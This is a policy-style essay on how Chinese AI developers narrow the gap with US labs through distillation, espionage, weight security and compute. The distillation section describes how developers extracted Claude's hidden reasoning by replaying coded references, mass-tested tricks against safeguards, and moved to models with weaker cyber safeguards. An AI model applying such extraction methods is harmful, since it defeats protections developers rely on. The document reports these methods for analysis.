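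These papers show that Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American models, and that some do so openly. But the one example with a published count is far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but has not told companies to distil American models.

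### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It used Anthropic's disclosures from February and June to put the total at 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. SCSP labels these numbers as Anthropic's allegations and warns that a narrowing capability gap doesn't show what caused it to narrow.

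Its own chart gives reason to doubt that distillation was the main cause of China's progress. On Epoch's capabilities index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The gap was therefore smallest only a few months after the alleged campaigns began, and it widened while distillation was apparently growing, though it might have widened even more without distillation.

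Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, perhaps because these skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies put most of their effort into them, so the pattern of scores doesn't help much either.

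CNAS argues that the Chinese companies must benefit a lot from distillation, since it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to spend so much effort on it otherwise. But their effort shows only that distillation is worth what it costs, and renting answers through fake accounts may be quite cheap compared with hiring experts to write them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has not published the details. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, thinks the American lead would be much longer without distillation.

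### Making distillation harder

Developers look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send thousands of nearly identical prompts. Chhabra said that by July Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. But the proxy services that resell access open more. One Chinese service, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some customers use models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share their prompts with the model's developer.

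Alibaba's reported total for three months was more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. Better detection may explain part of that increase, but there is no sign that bans have reduced distillation overall.

Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning, since reasoning makes better training data than a bare answer. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference to the full version, and the reference lets Claude continue the conversation later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick. The vast majority failed, but the company then built a larger campaign around the few that worked. DeepSeek had earlier used a cruder method, asking Claude to imagine and write out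 the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic has since made it harder to expose the reasoning by altering a conversation, but it has not said how much difference this made.

The clearest success came from a narrower restriction, Fable's safeguards on cyber requests. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but the safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3 still became the best open model on Epoch's cyber index.

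Governments can help companies share information or punish those that distil models without permission. Kratsios warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but most of the exchanges Anthropic reported in September took place after the memo. American companies hesitate to share warning signs because of competition and privacy law, so CNAS wants official guidance that such sharing is allowed. It also wants sanctions on resellers and, if necessary, on the Chinese developers. Export rules alone may not be enough, because the US Commerce Department does not currently treat answers from a model served over the internet as controlled goods.

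Once one Chinese company has distilled a skill into an open-weight model, others can distil it from that model without using an American service. They can also see all of the model's token probabilities, so they can use the original, more efficient method of distillation.

### When the teacher is not for sale

A follower can distil only the models that a leader lets customers use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has never offered to the general public. This is weak evidence by itself that restricting access prevents distillation, since attempts may go undetected, but resellers can't sell access to a model if they can't open an account.

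This protection lasts only until someone releases a comparable model. Anthropic put Fable 5, which is based on Mythos, on general sale about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Followers could then learn from much of what Anthropic had held back. If Anthropic had waited longer, followers could still have learned from OpenAI's newest model, as Zhipu apparently did for hacking.

The effect also depends on what the leader had already released. If every American company stopped releasing new models but kept selling the old ones, followers could continue to distil those until they came close to the same level, after which further answers would help less and less. They would also keep everything they had already collected, and could still use the old models to grade their own models' work. Followers that relied on distillation could therefore catch up almost completely if the leaders paused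 development with their best models already on sale, but would fall further behind if the leaders kept improving their models in private.

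## Spread through espionage

A follower can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself, but it may be able to steal one. Stolen model weights give the follower one finished model immediately, while stolen algorithmic secrets give it a better way to build all its later models.

### What each theft is worth

Someone who steals a model's weights learns the network's size and layout, but not the data, practice tasks and failed experiments behind it. The thief can also distil from the stolen model, and the leader can't stop this by closing an account, as it could if the thief were distilling through the leader's own service.

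Suppose again that a leader and a follower each gain two points a month and are six months apart, and that the follower does all its own research. When the follower steals the leader's best weights, its lag drops to zero. The leader keeps improving while the stolen model stays the same, so three months later the lag is three months. After six months, the follower's own models are as good as the stolen one, and the lag is six months again. Unless the stolen model speeds up the follower's research, the follower has to keep stealing to stay less than six months behind.

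A stolen method takes longer to help, but the benefit lasts longer. If capability depends only on effective compute, a method that multiplies what a developer gets from each chip by g shortens the lag by

12 · ln g / ln G months

where G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. If G is ten and the method doubles efficiency, the lag shrinks by 3.6 months. The follower has to train a new model before it sees any gain, which might take three months. After that, all its models benefit until the date when it would have found the method by itself.

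| Months after the theft | Lag with no theft | Lag with stolen weights | Lag with a stolen method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |

The results change if the leader pauses on the day of the theft. The follower with the stolen weights matches the leader immediately but needs six months to build anything better, while the follower with the stolen method overtakes the leader after about three months. A leader planning a pause therefore has as much reason to guard its methods as its weights.

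Neither theft replaces chips, which a follower needs both to run a stolen model and to profit from a stolen method.

### East Germany's spies

The best measurements of how much espionage helps a follower come from East Germany. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied more and more on its secret police, the Stasi, to steal what it couldn't buy. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's records to estimate how much the stolen technology helped East German industry in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020).

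The records list 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the informant's code name and some keywords for each. They cover 2,968 informants. Half of these sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. In an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe using the keywords to match items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

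They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output that its labour and capital don't account for. They wanted to know whether the gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ·S/Y + η·P − θ·ln(W/E) + industry effect + year effect

W and E are West and East German productivity, and the change is over the next three years. S is the number of items stolen in the previous three years, Y is the industry's output in millions of euros, and P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, which stands in for ordinary research. The draft's main estimate of ρ was −0.049. The standard deviation of S/Y across industries was 1.4, and an increase of that size narrowed the productivity gap by about 7 percentage points.

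This correlation doesn't prove that the spying caused the gains. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would overstate the benefit of spying, or on those it expected to fall behind, which would understate it. Glitz and Meyersson therefore estimated the effect using only the flow of information they could predict from where informants already worked in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could influence it. They made a separate estimate using the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimates of ρ were −0.066 and −0.121, larger in magnitude than the main one, though the differences could be due to chance. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, which supports a causal interpretation because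 those countries never received it.

The published paper concludes that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 2017 draft put West German productivity 189 per cent above East German productivity in 1989 and estimated that the gap would otherwise have been 6.3 percentage points larger, which makes the ratio only about 2 per cent lower. The draft found a bigger effect in electronics, where the gap was 416 per cent and would have been 562 per cent without the spying. But West German electronics firms were still about five times as productive after two decades of very successful spying.

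A few high-quality items produced most of East Germany's gains from spying, and the spying helped most in the industries closest to the West German level. Chinese AI companies are close to the American frontier and have the skills to use what they get, so a stolen secret would probably help them more than one helped a typical East German factory.

Spying also reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Meyersson said espionage is "a way to keep up" but not to become a world leader, according to the news site OODA Loop. Stolen material could also arrive late. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the main deliveries came between May and September 1988. A secret that took 18 months to arrive would be of little use in AI, where followers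 are only months behind.

### Cases in court

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is the case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The listed secrets did not include model weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He also told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

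In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US government called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to Chinese officials, only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

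The theft convictions stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one year less a day and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned Ding's company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities (Voice of America, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

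There is no public evidence that Ding's theft helped any Chinese developer. The defence told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Still, Ding copied documents for about a year, and the first charges came almost two years after he started.

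Earlier American convictions involved self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google before starting a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. The FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, in 2018 as he was about to fly to China. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days in prison.

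Model weights have also got out, but the best-known cases were public leaks rather than thefts by a rival. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

### How well the leaders guard their secrets

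Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
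| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Outsiders don't know where the leading companies stand on this scale. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offers only the speaker's personal estimate because the information isn't public. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not claim protection against states that made it a particular target. That would put Anthropic around level 3.

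Level 5 was still under development in 2026. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force still building prototypes to make level 5 something companies could adopt. Parrack wrote in October that the leading companies were not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need help. He may well be right, but he cites the 2024 RAND report, which doesn't cover what the companies have built since.

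Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights, which a developer can keep in a few well-protected places. An important method may be recorded in code, documents and messages and known to dozens of researchers, any of whom could give it away in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five security levels for these secrets too. The lowest two mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The third adds formal classification and stronger checks on insiders. At the top two, researchers might have to work in isolated buildings, undergo intensive vetting and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and need government support.

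### Thefts that nobody has noticed

Court cases are a poor guide to the amount of theft because they include only thieves who got caught. West Germany exposed few of the Stasi's industrial informants. Historians know the scale of the operation mainly because the Stasi's database happened to survive after the Berlin Wall fell.

Companies may also keep quiet about the thefts they do discover. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company believed the hacker was a private individual.

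Outsiders also cannot detect theft from the lag. If a follower announces a method two months after the leader starts using it in secret, the follower may have stolen the idea, hired somebody who knew it or discovered it independently. The seven-month average already reflects any theft that has helped Chinese companies. The lag does make one kind of theft unlikely, since a company that regularly stole the newest American weights and sold access to them would be much less than seven months behind. But a government could keep stolen weights for its own hackers or armed forces, and no public benchmark would show that it had them.

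### Securing a lead before extending it

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying secrets or distilling models. On this view, a leader that slows down to improve its security gives up months of lead that it couldn't count on keeping.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and would lose three of those months by slowing down to secure its work. Suppose also that one successful theft wipes out the lead. The expected lead is then

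6·(1 − p) months if it races, and 3·(1 − q) months if it slows down

where p and q are the chances of such a theft in each case. If better security brings the chance down to 20 per cent, slowing down gives an expected lead of 2.4 months. Racing gives less than that only if p is above 60 per cent. At 80 per cent the leader would expect to keep just 1.2 months by racing, so slowing down would cost it nothing and actually improve its position. At 30 per cent racing would give 4.2 months, and slowing down would be expensive. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies has a good estimate of p.

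The assumption that one theft wipes out the lead is also too strong if the leader keeps developing better models. As the earlier example showed, stolen weights lose their value within months unless the thief can also steal the next model. Parrack's argument is stronger when theft is repeated, when the thief takes a major method, or when the leader has stopped advancing.

Others reply that a leader can improve its security without slowing down. Mostly different people protect data centres and design models, so a rich company can pay for both at once. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before the company's chief executive called for pacing, argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip export controls and disrupting distillation. That plan didn't require American companies to slow their research.

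This reply is convincing for weights, at least up to the middle security levels. It is less convincing for algorithmic secrets, because the strictest security measures stop researchers from sharing ideas freely, which slows research whether or not the company has chosen to slow down.

If the strictest protections take years to prepare, a three-month slowdown would allow time only for simpler measures, such as limiting who can see a complete method. These might stop another insider like Ding but probably not a determined state. A leader that wants stronger protection without a general slowdown could start preparing the strictest protections early and delay training a particularly dangerous model until its security is good enough for that model.

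## Computing power as a limit on catching up

A follower can learn a leader's methods through any of these channels and still lack the chips to use them. Once ideas have spread, the speed of its own research depends largely on how many experiments it can run.

### What the chips are for

AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample of how a company might report its compute use, with 64 per cent going to research on new capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers.

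Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute a year, a follower has 10, and one frontier training run takes 8. Both can complete the run, but the leader then has 92 units left and the follower has 2, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 46-fold gap in compute for everything else. This is how a Chinese company can release a model close to the best American ones while being far behind in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that a country with less compute can still train competitive models but can't try as many approaches or deploy AI as widely.

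### How large the gap is

Parrack's ratio of about nine to one between American and Chinese AI compute is a fairly high estimate. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, and RAND's 2025 figures imply a little over six to one. Nobody has an exact count, partly because some of China's chips are smuggled or in other countries.

The most detailed evidence comes from a single site, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from the rooftop cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips are probably inside. It estimates that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual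 unit for such comparisons, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

Huawei's Horinger data centre is about two years behind the world's largest. Epoch AI lists a Google data centre with about 80,000 H100-equivalents as the largest in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A data centre of that size would have set the record in late 2024, so Horinger's lag would grow to more than three years.

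China is mainly short of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a much smaller gap than the one in chips.

Gaps between individual companies vary. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. The national gap is wider than 3.5 times, presumably because the United States has more leading labs, as well as cloud companies with vast numbers of chips.

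### Falling costs help both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget takes every developer further, including the leader. They write the performance p of a model as

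p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ turns money into arithmetic operations and fₐ turns operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ, and better methods improve fₐ. In 2017, for example, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5.

Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut training costs about 3.6-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $28 million in a year, and a developer with a budget of $10 million could afford it after about 22 months. But by then a developer with $100 million could train a model that costs $1 billion today, so it would still discover new capabilities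 first.

This assumes that everyone gets the same improvements. A leader that keeps its methods secret or raises its spending faster can widen the gap. The smaller developer can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. For instance, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves accuracy by almost nothing.

The access effect also limits what restraint can do. If a leader pauses, chip makers and other researchers keep making its current capabilities cheaper to match, and more developers can eventually afford to match them without copying anything.

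All of these figures concern the cost of training a model. The cost of using one can fall much faster.

A falling price for using AI is a better guide to how quickly people will be able to afford a capability than to how quickly rivals will be able to build it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a large model that costs $1 per task to run, then spends $5 million distilling it into a small model that does the same tasks for 10 cents each. The cost of use has fallen by 90%, but a rival starting from nothing and without access to the large model's outputs would have to pay for both training runs. Developers can also improve a small model by training it for longer than usual, which raises the cost of training and lowers the cost of use.

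### Whether better methods can replace chips

A follower with few chips has good reason to look for methods that save compute. It can also take more risks, because it loses less when a training run fails. But a developer often needs a lot of compute to test whether a method still works in a large model. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, also save more compute at larger scale.

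In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by inventing, copying and distilling. It considers distillation the most helpful of the three. It says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could still close the gap, and that its evidence is limited.

This conclusion is about reaching the frontier; a follower can still get quite close. If everyone's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example of a stolen method, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods stays one year behind. If the leader has 3.5 times as much compute, the lag is six and a half months. That is close to the seven-month average for Chinese models, so a shortage of chips could account for nearly all of their lag if methods spread freely. The growth rate is only an assumption, and faster growth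 would shorten the lag.

### How much research speed the chips buy

Parrack's case for a slowdown rests on the American advantage in compute. More chips let a company run more experiments at once and use more AI agents as researchers. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

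relative speed ≈ √(relative compute)

If the American lab uses only part of its normal research compute, this rule gives:

| Share of normal research compute | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Research speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The American lab could therefore match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its own chips. Or it could use twice as much research compute as its rival, extend its lead and spend the remaining 43 per cent on safety and security. Larsen and Dean's sample company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute, which is about the reduction needed to match a rival.

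The square root is a guess, but the break-even point doesn't depend on it, because two labs with equal compute, methods and staff should do research at the same speed. A bigger weakness is that the calculation compares only the two labs' own research. If the Chinese lab also gains from diffusion, it will close in on a leader that does research at the same speed.

Chips also matter after training. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

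Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

### If China pooled its chips

A nine-to-one national advantage in computing power does little for an American company that can't use its competitors' chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab.

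The numbers support this objection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. xAI had about as much compute as was smuggled, so China as a whole had about three times as much as xAI.

Parrack replies that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American lab could match that amount with a small fraction of its own. That looks too optimistic. Half of China's total compute at the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Colossus 2 has now, and China has added more chips since.

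Pooling would still be difficult. China's chips are of different makes and spread across many places, and companies such as Alibaba would have to take them from paying customers. CSIS also expects that training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, which would make it harder for China to keep up even with pooled compute. But pooling might work in the next few years, which is when a slowdown would happen. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, but only if competing companies agreed or the government forced them to.

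### If export controls failed

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip there under licence, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

Legal chip sales to China could narrow the gap in computing power faster than anything else. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell its B30A chip there. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

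Smuggling is already an important source of computing power for China. Epoch AI estimated its scale in two ways, from chips that went missing from legal supply chains and from chips on sale in China's grey market. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Epoch guesses that only about a quarter of such diversion becomes public. The supply-chain method gave a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the grey-market method about 700,000. The combined 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

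Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips together have nearly half the computing power of Horinger. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's foreign cloud compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is larger than China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

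Rented chips are easier to take away than smuggled ones, because the owner can close the renter's account. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills that, according to the American Action Forum, are meant to preserve the American advantage.

Chinese chip production is likely to loosen the limit more slowly. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. China's chipmakers also lack the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML produces (AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins*). Epoch AI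 describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Epoch AI, by contrast, thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese production is hard to expand. It is much less sure about later years.

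A slowdown in American research would make a failure of the controls more harmful, though it wouldn't cause one. If the leading American lab's compute advantage fell from 3.5 to 1.75 times, it would need 57 per cent of its normal research compute to match its Chinese rival, up from 29 per cent. Parrack's case for slowing down is therefore much stronger if the government enforces the controls, closes the rental route and doesn't approve large sales.

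### If the leader lost its lead by accident

A leader that chooses to slow to near its rival's speed can easily misjudge how far ahead it is, especially if the rival keeps its best model private. If the leader fell behind, its spare chips would help it recover. On Parrack's numbers, an American lab that found itself three months behind could catch up in a little over three months by returning to full speed.

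That is probably too short, because his estimate assumes that both labs have equally capable models. A Chinese lab that had pulled ahead would have better models to do its AI research. In April Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in AI research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. As those gains grow, a small lead becomes harder to reverse, although the lab with more chips can run more copies of its models to do research. A lab relying on spare compute to regain the lead would have to notice early that it had fallen behind, while its models were still nearly as good as its rival's.

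## How long a leader that slows down stays ahead

A leader considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen to its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer think this matters more than how many months Chinese models are behind today. If China and the United States can't reach a deal, any slowdown would have to start among American companies alone, and China might catch up while they held back.

Their division of Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived ones needs one adjustment for estimating how long a lead lasts. Distillation and theft should yield less and less as a follower closes in on a leader that has stopped, but smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks and help from existing American models would keep coming, so they belong with the follower's own research in this estimate.

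### A formula for catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan puts the two kinds of progress into a simple model. G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at

a + δG

units of capability a month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the same speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

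Own research closes the same amount every month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap is G₀ on the day the leader stops, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ)·ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt.

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace with the leader moved at a + δG₀, so its calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

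T*/lag = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, and the follower takes exactly as long as its lag to catch up. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important. This is Gan's first proposition, and it is why a leader that halts may stay ahead for longer than its measured lead.

Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower keeps pace six months behind, so the gap is six units. If u is 3.9, the follower gains 0.204 units a month from its own research and 0.796 from diffusion. Dividing 0.796 by the six-unit gap gives δ = 0.133. If the leader stops, the follower needs ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up, which is twice its lag.

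The table compares this follower with three others. All of them are six units behind when the leader stops.

| Months after the halt | All own research (a = 1) | Mostly diffusion (a = 0.204, δ = 0.133) | Diffusion halved from the day of the halt | No diffusion from the day of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 units | 6 units | 6 units | 6 units |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
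| 12 | Follower is ahead | 0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Catch-up time | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months | 29 months |

Even the follower with the 12-month catch-up time closes half the gap in less than four months. A leader that wants to stay comfortably ahead therefore has much less time than T*.

Blocking diffusion helps more if the leader does it early. If the leader halves δ a year before it stops, the gap grows from six units to about nine during that year, because the follower can no longer keep pace. The follower then takes about 21 months to catch up instead of 16.

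### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader keeps advancing at a reduced speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month. It settles where the three terms balance, at

G* = (v − a)/δ

Gan's second proposition follows from this. A leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, but the follower eventually passes a slower leader if both keep going.

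If the leader in the example slows to half speed, it ends up about 2.2 units ahead. The follower can't go faster than the leader for long, so it slows to half speed too. This is a mathematical version of the argument in *America First* that American companies can slow the whole field by themselves. But slowing down would leave them with a smaller lead. If the leader later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in under seven months.

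At a tenth of its normal speed, the leader is slower than the follower's own research and loses the lead after about 16 months.

A lead that shrinks in a pause can also grow back. If the leader stops for six months, the gap falls from six units to 1.9. When the leader returns to full speed, the follower has little left to copy and can't keep up, so the gap moves back towards six units. It takes the leader about five months to regain half of what it lost. If the follower instead did all its own research at the leader's speed, the same pause would permanently erase the lead.

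If negotiations with China failed, Lifland would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. In Gan's model, that speed is a, the speed of China's own research.

In Gan's fuller model, compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. The leader normally puts half its compute into research on new capabilities, but it could stay ahead indefinitely with only 0.86 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. If the real threshold were near 0.86 per cent, American companies could stop almost all of their capabilities research and still lead.

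### Where the 12 months come from

Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and a lead of four to eight months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. Both figures are judgements in a worked example, not estimates from data. Gan then calculated how much diffusion the follower would need for both to be true.

For a six-month lead, the share is 80 per cent of the follower's progress in the simple model and 81 per cent in the fuller one. Nobody measured these shares. Gan derived them from the 12-month figure, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

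The result also depends heavily on the size of the lead. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent, and an eight-month lead 58 per cent. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. At nine months, the share would be about 45 per cent.

Six months is a reasonable starting estimate of the American lead. Abu Baker (2026) argued on a web forum, in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, that American companies could slow down for about a month without risking that lead. Another user replied with a comparison from Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162, and the first American model to beat that score had come out exactly six months earlier.

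It is more informative to start from the diffusion share, s, and work out the catch-up time. The formula then becomes

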